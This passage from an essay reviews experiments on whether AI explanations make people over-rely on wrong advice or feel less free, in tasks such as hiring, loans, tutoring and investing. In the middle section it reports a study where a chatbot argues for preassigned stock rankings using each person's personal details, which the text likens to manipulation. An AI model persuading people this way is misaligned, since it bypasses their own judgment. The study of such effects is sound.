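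They also recommend giving people and AI separate tasks, so that people don't spend their time correcting a machine. In one breast cancer screening study, a radiologist and an AI system examined images independently, and patients had further tests if either found something suspicious. This approach detected more cancers and saved work. By contrast, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% in a study where a language model wrote the first draft. In hiring, the manager could read all the applications while the system separately looked for good candidates he had missed.

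Institutions must also allow people to disagree with an AI's advice. Doctors formally keep the power to choose, but those who prescribe more than NarxCare advises may be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences. A better explanation of the advice would not remove that risk.

When separate tasks aren't practical, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the AI, much as pilots train to maintain their skills. To protect values, they propose positive friction, meaning small obstacles that make people stop and reflect, and systems that adapt to each user's values. They acknowledge there is little evidence yet on whether the warnings, training and friction would work this way, though other researchers have tested related designs.

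Adapting to the user's values could also backfire. A manager who distrusts career gaps might get rationales that emphasise them, which would give him less reason to question his view. The system would also need a model of what persuades him or matters to him, and a developer could use that model to steer him, as Nudge-XAI does with its traders. Buijsman and colleagues want to combine adaptation with friction, so that he would at least have occasions to ask whether he still agrees with the values the system has learned from him.

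## Experiments on whether explanations change what people choose

If an explanation gives a manager a good reason to interview someone and he changes his mind, he has lost no freedom. How often explanations change decisions is therefore weak evidence of steering. Explanations that lead people to follow wrong advice are stronger evidence, because they persuade people without helping them judge. It also matters whether people read the reasons before following the advice, since reasons nobody read can't have informed the decision.

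To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare people who see the AI's answer and an explanation with people who see only the answer. They also need to know what people would have decided alone, because someone who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. Many experiments therefore ask for a first decision before showing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how well people judge when to rely on AI, and 20 used this method. But people who have already committed to an answer may resist advice more than someone, such as a manager, who sees the recommendation first.

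### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

Early studies often found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their results. If an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and explanations make people follow it five percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong, people will make four more correct decisions and one more mistake. Their accuracy rises by three points, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

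Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online, some to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive and others to answer multiple-choice logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was correct on about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. After screening, each condition had about 100 people. In one condition people worked alone, in another they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and in the rest they also saw explanations. The explanations for reviews highlighted the words that supported the answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each possible answer, including the wrong ones, so these explanations gave plausible reasons rather than showing how the AI had decided.

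People working alone were right about the beer reviews 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which was better than the AI by itself. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, they raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

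The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task and may have learned to rely on it less. So an explanation doesn't always make wrong advice more convincing, and may even help a reader who can see that the advice is wrong.

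### When checking is easy

People may follow wrong advice because checking it takes too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea with 731 people in five studies. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI also showed its path as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

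In the first study, with 340 people, the line reduced overreliance on large mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no detectable difference on small and medium ones. The second study replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace through the maze themselves. These were no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw a line that turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them overrelied. Another study, with 114 people, found less overreliance when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

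Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. If so, some overreliance is a choice about how to spend one's time, and not every case should count as a loss of freedom. An online worker who earns four dollars for 20 minutes of mazes may be content to trust the AI, but a manager who saves time the same way risks misjudging someone else's application.

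The good result may not extend far beyond mazes. When the highlighted line crosses a wall, anyone can see that the answer is wrong. Most explanations of hiring or lending decisions are more like the written directions. A manager who reads that a candidate "should settle in quickly" has no such visible error to look for, and could check the claim only by doing most of the assessment himself.

### Reasons written by language models

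In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how rationales written by a language model affect decisions. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct. For every decision, they saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read a rationale, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

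The rationales made no significant difference to accuracy. People who read neutral rationales followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction. The researchers had expected reliance to rise further as the text became more persuasive, but it tapered off with the extreme version, possibly because people found its exaggerated language unconvincing. If so, a manager has more reason to be wary of a calm, reasonable rationale than of an obviously exaggerated one.

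Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed the AI noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. When people saw rationales, much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in agreement.

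An experiment on tutoring lets us estimate how much of people's error comes from the AI's answer and how much from its reasons. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Each participant judged 20 cases in each of five conditions, and the AI was wrong about four of the 20. The table shows how often people were wrong on the cases the AI got wrong.

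| What people saw | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| The AI's answer | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Answer and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Answer and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Answer, highlighted words and written reasons | 71.8% | 83.9% |

These were hard cases, and people got about half of them wrong without help. For the tutors, the AI's answer added about 14 percentage points to the error rate, and the written reasons added another nine. For the online participants, the answer added about 22 points and the reasons four. The recommendation thus influenced both groups more than the explanation did. Across the conditions, written reasons significantly increased overreliance, but highlighting did not. Written reasons also made people less likely to reject correct advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

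Tutors spent about six seconds on a case when they saw only the AI's answer and about ten when they also saw written reasons. The extra time counts against the idea that people agree with explained advice only because they are in a hurry, although the tutors must have spent some of it reading.

Other recent experiments are less discouraging, or at least more mixed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (with an uncertainty range from no gain to 33%), which amounted to two to four percentage points. The experiment detected no loss in people's ability to overrule wrong advice. But it also detected no difference between the effect of explanations on following right advice and on following wrong advice, so it isn't clear that people became better at telling the two apart.

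In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, although the explanation had not made them more accurate. Judging from the test statistics, only about 27 people took part, too few to rule out a small benefit or harm from the explanations.

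*AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an article in the trade publication iStart, describes research on innovation screening in which narrative explanations could stop people from overruling flawed AI advice. Organisations often add explanations to such systems so that staff will notice bad advice.

### What the pooled studies show

Combining many experiments in a meta-analysis should give a steadier estimate than a single experiment, because experiments differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. In the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) found that people generally did better with explained AI advice than with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than with the same kind of support without explanations (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains,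 so the true benefit may be even smaller.

The type of explanation did not by itself significantly affect performance in Haag's analysis. This is consistent with the maze studies, where a line worked and written directions did not. The maze results depended on how easily a reader could check the answer, which a label such as "text" or "highlighting" doesn't show. Explanations can also steer people a good deal while producing only a small average gain, since they can improve some decisions and worsen others, as they did with the beer reviews.

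Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people and AI together usually did worse than whichever was better alone. Only ten of the studies had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, people have little chance to discover when they should distrust the AI.

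The estimates are in Hedges' g, which here is the difference in performance between the human-AI team and the better of the person and the AI working alone, in standard deviations. For AI with explanations but no feedback, the estimate was −0.31. With both explanations and feedback it was +0.30, though the uncertainty ranged from −0.18 to +0.48. Because the comparison is not with people who received the same advice unexplained, the negative estimate doesn't mean that explanations made people perform worse than they would have with that advice alone.

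Berger and colleagues emphasise that these are correlations. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within the same experiment, and the estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without it. Feedback also looks less decisive in the individual experiments. Bansal and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both told people after every case whether they had been right, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback only during training, yet highlighted paths reduced overreliance on hard mazes.

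Even if feedback does help, a manager often won't get it. He may find out after a year that someone he hired was a poor choice, but he will rarely learn how a rejected candidate would have done. If a rationale persuades him to reject a good candidate, he is unlikely to discover the mistake.

Raees and Papangelis also found mixed results when they looked at attempts to improve people's reliance on AI. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, was among the methods with positive results, but the example-based and feature-based explanations they list had no clear effect. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or online workers. Doctors and managers know more about their work and have more to lose, and either could make them check advice more carefully. But expertise doesn't guarantee better decisions. The trained tutors resisted the AI's mistakes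 better than the online participants did, but they also rejected more of its good advice and were less accurate overall.

### Do people read the explanations?

The experiments so far leave open whether people used the content of the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had assumed that participants would read them, and were surprised by their data. Their analysis covers 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, supposedly to get struggling students extra help. In each of 15 rounds, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 rounds. One group got no explanation, and the other three got feature attributions, each in a different format: highlighting, a bar chart or text.

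In the second round of data collection, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the plainly wrong option that the AI had advised against. Of the participants who saw this test, 87% failed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

This result doesn't necessarily mean that people click through without thinking. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. People generally took only about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them, and someone who has already reached an answer has little reason to study an argument for it. Some of the 87% may also have noticed the strange instruction and decided to ignore it, which would be sensible outside an experiment.

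Participants took care over the task itself. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, but these figures include the group that got no explanations, so they don't show that explanations helped. Someone who always copied the AI would have been right 73% of the time. Final choices made in under two seconds were right slightly more often than those that took over 20 seconds, perhaps because people decided quickly when the case was easy.

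When the AI contradicted people's first choice, they switched to its answer 43% of the time. They switched in 48% of the cases where the AI was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference, but in that 34% they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

The format of the explanation strongly affected how often people switched, even though all three formats presented the same kind of information. Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and a bar chart by about 4.9, while highlighting had no clear effect. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73% of the time) as when it was right (77%). Among people with AI experience, those who read text switched 37% of the time when the AI was wrong and 51% when it was right.

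This is some of the best evidence that how reasons are presented can steer people. But the estimates are imprecise (for text, the multiplier could be anywhere from about two to 22), and the figures for people with and without AI experience come from small groups. Spillner and colleagues also tested text and bar charts in a later round than the other conditions, with a different AI model, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

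They also suggest that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI has good grounds, much as a reader may trust an article with footnotes without checking them. Their experiment can't settle this. To test it, researchers could give one group reasons that fit the case and another group equally long text that would fit any case. If both groups switched equally often, the content of the reasons would have little effect on whether people switch.

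### Arguments that fit the person

A language model can also adapt its reasons to the reader. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested this with 240 Americans with stock market experience. Participants ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and the evidence supported more than one ranking.

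The researchers decided in advance which ranking the chatbot would defend, rotating through all six possible orders regardless of what the participant thought or needed. For half the participants, the chatbot connected its arguments to their values and to facts such as their job, age, income and household. It might tell someone, "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip." Separately, for half the participants, it matched its tone to their personality. The evidence about the companies and the sequence of the argument stayed the same.

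With arguments tailored to their circumstances, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. Matching the tone had a smaller effect, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

A changed ranking could have moved in any direction, so Rahman and colleagues also measured whether people moved towards the chatbot's ranking. They added up how many places each company was from its position in the chatbot's ranking. If the chatbot ranked the companies A, B, C and a participant ranked them B, A, C, the distance was two. The largest possible distance was four. On average, people moved 0.98 places closer without tailored arguments and 1.48 places closer with them. The odds of moving further towards the chatbot roughly doubled with tailored arguments.

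Participants who heard tailored arguments did not rate the chatbot as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy than other participants did, but they did report being more influenced by it. A survey that asked only about trust would therefore have missed the effect. Tailoring changed how participants ranked the companies but had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest in each one.

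The chatbot may have made people less free, although no ranking was wrong and so nobody followed bad advice as the maze players did. It can also be reasonable to change one's mind after hearing how an investment fits one's age and income. But the chatbot would have used the same facts about a person's life to defend any of the six rankings, so it can't have succeeded by finding the one that suited them best. This comes close to what Klenk calls manipulation, since the researchers assigned the conclusion first and the chatbot then looked for the arguments most likely to appeal to the listener. As it did so, it occasionally reminded people that the decision was theirs.

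All 240 people heard arguments from the AI, so the experiment measures the effect of tailoring, not of explanation itself. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026) included a group that got film recommendations without explanations. The other participants got either a generic explanation or one that referred to films they had already seen. All 759 participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to watch each film.

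The average rating was 4.61 without an explanation, 4.85 with one that referred to earlier films and 4.36 with a generic one. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and for each person rating several films, the benefit of referring to earlier films remained, but the drop for generic explanations was no longer significant. Some of the generic explanations may have been off-putting, such as one that described *Interstellar* as "a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness".

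The effect was modest, a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and Feng and colleagues recorded how willing people said they were to watch a film, not whether they watched it. With films, it is also hard to tell a successful explanation from a manipulative one, because a person who is talked into a film may enjoy it. One man the researchers interviewed didn't want to see any of the recommended films, but felt he understood that they weren't for him. Defenders of explanations hope for this kind of understanding, but an experiment that measured only willingness to watch would count his case as a failure.

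### Options that people never consider

None of these experiments recorded how many options people considered, so they can't show whether explanations draw attention away from some options. Raees and Papangelis discuss measures such as accuracy, agreement with the AI, changes of decision and overreliance, but not the number of options considered.

The tasks would have made such a count difficult anyway. A student passes or fails, a maze has four exits, and the three companies stay on the screen throughout, so participants cannot overlook an option the way the loan applicant overlooks the smaller loan.

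The closest evidence comes from a condition in which Bansal and colleagues explained the AI's second most likely answer as well as its first. For a review, they highlighted the negative words as well as the positive ones. When the AI was unsure, people who saw the case for both answers agreed with its recommendation less often than people who saw only the case for the first. Agreeing less often did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but the result suggests that people rely more on a recommendation when the explanation leaves out the case for the alternative.

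These experiments also provide little evidence about people affected by AI decisions, because their participants judged reviews, students or investments and never had to decide what to do after a refusal. To study how applicants respond, researchers could give everyone the same loan application and tell one group only that the lender had refused it. A second group would read that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and a third would read about several possible changes. Everyone would then list what they might do next and choose a plan.

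The group told only that they were refused would show which options people think of without an explanation. If people who read an explanation listed fewer options, that would not by itself show harm, since a good explanation can help people discard plans that would never have worked. The researchers would need to include at least one option that suits the applicant's goals better than a higher income, and check whether people whose explanation mentioned income were less likely to find it.

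## Experiments and surveys on whether people feel less free

Researchers who want to know how free people feel have to ask them, because counting the options people think of would not reveal it. The manager could overlook a good candidate and still be sure that the decision was his, and the applicant could know every route to a loan and still feel that the bank was controlling her life.

It matters whom researchers ask. Some have asked people who decide with AI advice or imagine doing so, and others have asked people who watch a stranger use an AI system. Studies of explanations for people affected by AI decisions have mostly measured outcomes such as fairness or which explanation people prefer, rather than whether people feel less free. In some of these studies, participants played an adviser or the official who passes on the explanation, not the person who was refused.

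### Deciding with a list of reasons

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) asked 557 business students to consider ten decisions at work, such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier. An AI system recommended an option for each one. Half the students read only a brief recommendation, and the other half also read six to eight bullet points of reasons. After each scenario, all the students rated seven statements from 1 to 5, including "I would feel this decision is MY decision."

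The average rating was 3.73 with the reasons and 3.84 without them. Both groups leaned towards agreeing that the decision would be theirs, and the reasons weakened that agreement slightly. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = −0.19). If someone picked one student at random from each group, the student without the reasons would report more autonomy about 55% of the time.

Margondai and colleagues call this effect robust, but they give no significance test for the overall difference. Their averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.02, so a difference this large would appear about one time in fifty if the reasons had no effect. The students saw ten scenarios, but the researchers refer to "all six tested scenarios" in their results and don't explain what happened to the other four. Only two of the six showed a significant difference (p = 0.016 and p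 = 0.030), and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests. However, the difference was in the same direction in all six, which gives the claimed effect some support.

The comparisons between subgroups are weaker. Margondai and colleagues write that men lost twice as much autonomy as women, based on drops of 0.137 and 0.063 points. That difference is well within its margin of error, so men and women may have reacted in the same way. They also report that the effect vanished among students aged 23 to 25 and suggest that experience protects people. But the 35 students aged 26 or over had the largest drop of any age group, at 0.142 points. No age group showed a significant effect on its own.

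Margondai and colleagues conclude that detailed explanations benefit people who score high on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity about ideas. These students rated their autonomy at 3.95 with the reasons and 3.89 without them. With 81 students in one group and 101 in the other, a difference of 0.06 could easily be chance. There is somewhat better evidence that these students reacted differently from the rest, but testing five personality traits, gender, age, year of study, experience with AI and attitudes to AI can be expected to produce a pattern or two by chance.

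The wording of the statements also limits what the study can show. The students rated how they *would* feel. In the described procedure, they read the situation, look at the recommendation and fill in the ratings, but never enter a decision. Their answers are therefore predictions by people with nothing at stake. A manager who reads the same bullet points and then has to tell a candidate she didn't get the job may feel differently about whose decision it was.

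Margondai and colleagues propose three mechanisms. A long list of reasons may make it hard to depart from the recommendation, suggest that the AI has already done the analysis and the person only needs to approve it, or make the decision look too difficult to judge alone. All three are plausible, but the study measured none of them. Another possibility is that reading up to 80 bullet points made the students tired or bored and lowered their ratings of everything. A third group given equally long background text without reasons would have helped to rule this out.

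At the end of the session, the students answered more general questions about working with AI. On autonomy, the two groups gave almost identical answers, 3.38 with the reasons and 3.37 without (p = 0.89). Margondai and colleagues take this to mean that explanations reduce ownership only in the moment and leave broader attitudes unchanged. They may be right, but the first effect could also be fragile. Judging by the statistics, only about two thirds of the students answered the later question, which makes a small difference harder to detect.

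On this evidence, a long rationale may slightly reduce how much people expect to feel that a decision is their own. The evidence does not justify the paper's proposal that regulators let explanations vary with personality, because rules that require explanations also exist for people such as the loan applicant, and nobody in this study was in her position.

### Control over the recommendation

*Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments on two ways of involving people in an AI system's recommendations, which were explaining the recommendations and letting people adjust them. People who could adjust the recommendations trusted and understood the system more, and complied with it more. Explanations helped people retrace the system's reasoning but made the task more complex, and whether they were useful depended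 on how well the person coped with complex tasks.

The added complexity fits one of the mechanisms Margondai and colleagues propose, although Westphal and colleagues' main results concern trust, understanding and compliance, not felt autonomy. Reactance theory would predict the rise in compliance, since people who feel free to change a recommendation have less reason to resist it. If the manager can reorder the AI's shortlist, he may accept more of its recommendations, both right and wrong. An employer that wants staff to follow its system has a motive to let them adjust it a little.

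### Taking options away

In *Give Me a Choice*, an AI removed options from some participants, whereas the business students kept all of theirs. The 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos, each ending in an emergency such as strong wind or a low battery. Six actions then appeared on the screen, and participants had seven seconds to pick one. Depending on the group, the AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. An action that would save the drone was always available in the first nine rounds, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

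Participants rated their autonomy on a seven-point scale after rounds one, five, nine and ten. The table shows how much higher each group's ratings were than those of the group with one available action, as estimated with the researchers' statistical model.

| Available actions | After round 1 | After round 5 | After round 9 | After round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
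| Four | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Six | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

After the first round, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They then grew, though not steadily, over about ten minutes of actual supervision, and so did the gap in how meaningful people found the task. A single questionnaire after someone first uses an AI system could therefore miss a loss of felt autonomy that builds up with use, and most studies of explanations use only short sessions.

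People with two actions felt about as autonomous as people with six, even though the software had removed four of their options. People with only one action did feel less free. In both groups, the missing actions were all wrong, so nobody who wanted to save the drone had lost anything useful. The ratings seem to depend mostly on whether there is any choice at all.

The researchers warn that if some choice is enough to keep people feeling autonomous, a designer could give them pseudo-choices of little practical importance. The manager's software might offer him two candidates, one plainly unsuitable, and he might still report that he felt free to choose.

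People who notice that they have no say in a decision may look for another way to affect it. *Give Me a Choice* describes a case study of loan officers whose main job had become typing information into an AI system and passing its decision on to applicants. Some of them began altering the data they entered to influence the result.

Among the drone supervisors who had at least two actions to choose from, those who felt more autonomous also chose correctly more often. Each extra point on the autonomy scale was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy. This doesn't show that feeling autonomous improves decisions, because success may have made participants feel more autonomous. They learned after every round whether they had saved the drone, and one of the two statements they rated was that they could "make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently."

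Comparing the two experiments suggests that reading reasons reduces people's sense of freedom much less than losing the last alternative does. The bullet points lowered the students' ratings by about 3% of the length of the scale. After ten rounds, having only one available action lowered the drone supervisors' ratings by 9% to 16%, depending on the comparison group. The comparison is rough because the experiments asked different questions.

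### Watching someone else use AI

In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied how explanations affect perceived autonomy, though with observers rather than users. Margondai and colleagues overlook this study when they write, five years later, that no research had examined the question. The 328 participants watched videos of someone using eight applications, including a film recommender, a thermostat, a car navigation system and a social media feed. For half the participants, the videos also showed a short on-screen reason for what the application did. After each video, participants rated five statements about autonomy, such as "The system let the user be in control of what they did," and five about reactance.

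Explanations had no clear overall effect on perceived autonomy. The coefficient was B = 0.04 (p = 0.092), which, given how the researchers coded the groups, means a difference of 0.08 points on a five-point scale. The plausible range runs from a loss of 0.02 points to a gain of 0.18. Explanations may therefore have helped slightly or not at all, but they are unlikely to have caused a loss as large as the business students reported. They also had no clear effect on reactance, that is, on how inclined participants were to think that the user would resist (coefficient 0.01, p = 0.72). Participants did notice the explanations, since those who saw them were much more likely to agree that the applications gave clear reasons.

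The effects differed between applications, which the overall averages don't show. An explanation for the car navigation system raised perceived autonomy by about half a point and lowered reactance by 0.36 points. For the thermostat, an explanation raised reactance by about a quarter of a point. Sankaran and colleagues suggest that explanations matter more when people have to act on advice immediately and feel the consequences. This fits the car navigation result, but they also describe the thermostat as working in real time, and its explanation increased reactance.

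Another difference between the two applications may explain the results better. The driver can use the reason for a suggested route to decide whether to follow it, while the thermostat gives its reason after it has already changed the temperature. One participant who had seen the explanations complained that the thermostat didn't let users apply their own preferences. The experiment wasn't designed to test this idea, and the applications also differ in other ways.

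The application affected the ratings more than the explanations did. Perceived autonomy averaged 3.88 for a fitness coach and 3.32 for the social media feed, a gap about seven times the overall effect of explanations. Participants objected that the feed was invasive and restricted what its user could see, and explaining why a post appears doesn't remove that restriction.

Observers may be poor judges of how free someone else feels, since they do not bear consequences such as missing a flight because of a detour. For the reactance statements, for example, participants had to predict whether users "might become angry" when the system restricted their choices. Sankaran and colleagues acknowledge that perceived autonomy, as their participants rated it, differs from the autonomy people experience when they use a system themselves, and they recommend longer studies with active users.

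### After a refusal

Langer and Valera, in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, doubt that findings about users of AI systems apply to affected people, who can't ignore the system's decision. They asked 138 people to imagine that they wanted to buy a house and that AI systems at five banks had turned down their loan applications. One rejection letter gave no reason. Two gave only a reason, either insufficient income or an insufficient bank balance. The last two suggested that the applicant would have a better chance with 10% more income or with a loan 10% smaller.

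| What the letter contained | How easy to act on | How fair | How attractive the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 1.71 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| A bare reason (average of two letters) | 3.12 | 2.97 | 2.72 |
| Advice to earn 10% more | 3.55 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| Advice to borrow 10% less | 3.94 | 3.37 | 3.00 |

On a scale from 1 to 5, any explanation scored higher than none, and advice scored higher than a bare reason. The gains are large compared with the differences in the autonomy experiments, though the design may account for part of this. Everyone saw all five letters, which makes a letter without a reason look worse than it might to an applicant who receives only that one. Advice also contains more information about the system than a bare reason does, and Langer and Valera accept that people may have liked it for that information instead.

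Langer and Valera did not measure autonomy. Feeling fairly treated and feeling able to act are related to autonomy, but people can feel fairly treated by a bank that leaves them few options. The study supports the view that people feel they can act on explanations, but whether explanations would also make them feel freer remains open.

The last two rows of the table matter for the applicant who never hears about the smaller loan. People found it easier to act on advice to borrow less than on advice to earn more, but the advice to borrow less made them like the bank less. The difference in perceived fairness was not significant. Langer and Valera reason that people ask for a certain amount because they need it, so a bank that tells them to ask for less seems unattractive. A bank that chose its explanations by customer ratings would therefore recommend a higher income and leave out the option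 people found easier, even if it had no wish to hide the smaller loan.

### How much direction do people want?

A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant a target but not instructions for how to reach it. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), Singh, Dourish and colleagues tested whether people would rather have instructions. They wrote three explanations for each of 15 loan decisions. One gave only the target, such as an income above $42,000. Another added a specific instruction, such as paying off a car loan. The third added a general direction, such as reducing total debt, which the researchers intended to guide people while preserving their autonomy.

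The specific instruction came first in 49% of 810 rankings, the general direction in 26% and the target alone in 25%. The version designed to protect autonomy was therefore much less popular as a first choice, although it was the most common second choice. But the 54 participants whose answers counted were playing loan officers, and they ranked the explanations by how suitable they were to send to a customer. People who receive such instructions may like them less than people who send them.

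Even in this role, some participants thought advice could go too far. In one case, a customer called Evan earned $30,000, and the instructions suggested that he change jobs, find a second job or get a promotion. Support for the specific instructions fell to 20 of the 54 participants, and 19 preferred to give him only the target. Several found the instructions condescending, and one preferred the target because it "doesn't try to get into Evan's personal life." This resembles Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's objection that advice on how to get a loan can imply a view of how to live.

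These comments seem to conflict with Langer and Valera's results, since their imaginary applicants reacted quite well to advice about income. The wording may account for the difference. Their letter gave a target of 10% more income without saying how to reach it, whereas Evan needed 40% more and received suggestions about his career, which can feel more intrusive than a target alone. Singh and colleagues measured only preferences, so they can't show whether Evan would have felt less free or just annoyed.

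### Preferring the explanation that costs more

People may also prefer an explanation that makes them miss a better option. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three experiments that come closest to testing this. Participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student was rated out of five stars in four skills, and taking a course in a skill would add a star. The counsellors chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the students were struggling to pay their rent.

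In the first experiment, the counsellors saw one of two kinds of explanation for each refusal. The counterfactual explanation gave a set of skill ratings that would have been enough for acceptance. The other kind, called reason codes, ranked the three most important skills, much like a principal-reason explanation. The system that produced the explanations had no information about the timetable or the rent. In some cases, the courses in the counterfactual explanation fitted into two semesters. In others, they took three, although a different selection would have got the student accepted after two.

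The success rate was almost the same with both explanations, at 78.5% with counterfactual explanations and 77.2% with reason codes. But when the advice didn't fit the timetable, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactual explanations and 2.47 with reason codes. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so these averages mean that roughly nine in ten of the counsellors' successful plans took three semesters with counterfactual explanations, compared with about half with reason codes. When the advice did fit, plans were slightly faster with counterfactual explanations, at 2.00 semesters against 2.08.

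Most counsellors followed the counterfactual explanation closely. This supports the worry that suggesting one path can draw attention away from a better one, but not conclusively. The advice was certain to work, while a faster plan was a gamble, and a careful counsellor might choose the certain route on purpose. However, the payments gave counsellors some reason to gamble. A successful plan earned a bonus of five cents if it took two semesters and one cent if it took three, so a faster plan was worth trying if its chance of success was above one in five. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, and Upadhyay and colleagues designed the timetables so that the advice would sometimes be bad. They showed that the problem can occur, but its frequency in real life depends on how often a lender or employer doesn't know something important to the applicant.

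The other two experiments tested possible improvements on reason codes. Adding the relative importance of each skill, as a feature attribution does, made no significant difference. Giving two counterfactual explanations instead of one raised the success rate above that of reason codes, but the plans were still slower when the advice didn't fit the timetable.

In all three experiments, people liked reason codes least. They preferred explanations that were no more successful than reason codes, or that took more of the students' time. Choosing a format from a survey of preferences would therefore have led to the wrong choice for a student about to lose her flat. The reported measures did not include autonomy, so the counsellors might have felt freer with either kind of explanation.

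### Why the findings differ

The business students reported slightly less autonomy when they got reasons, the observers saw little change, and the people who imagined applying for a loan welcomed every explanation. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the groups compared the explanations with different things. The students already had a recommendation they could reject, so a list of reasons added an argument on a matter they were supposed to decide. The loan applicants had no power over the decision, but they could still decide what to do next. An explanation gave them information they could use for this, while a letter without a reason gave them none.

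If this is right, explanations should make people feel more free when they concern something the person can still choose and don't try to make the choice for them. Telling the driver that a street is closed gives her a fact she can't see from behind the wheel and leaves her free to take another route. Six bullet points in favour of a supplier come closer to making the choice. But no study has asked both groups the same questions, or compared a new fact with an argument of the same length, so this remains a guess.

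The length of an explanation may also matter. Sankaran and colleagues used brief sentences and Margondai and colleagues used long lists, but neither study varied the amount of text. Margondai and colleagues cite earlier research in which moderate transparency helped but too much overwhelmed people.

The studies also use different ideas of autonomy. The students' statements included that the decision "reflects my values" and that they would be personally responsible for the consequences. A manager could agree with the first and reject the second. Sankaran and colleagues asked whether the system served the user's true interests, which a very controlling system might do well. When researchers average ratings of such statements into one score, two people who gave opposite answers can get the same score.

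### Feeling free and being free

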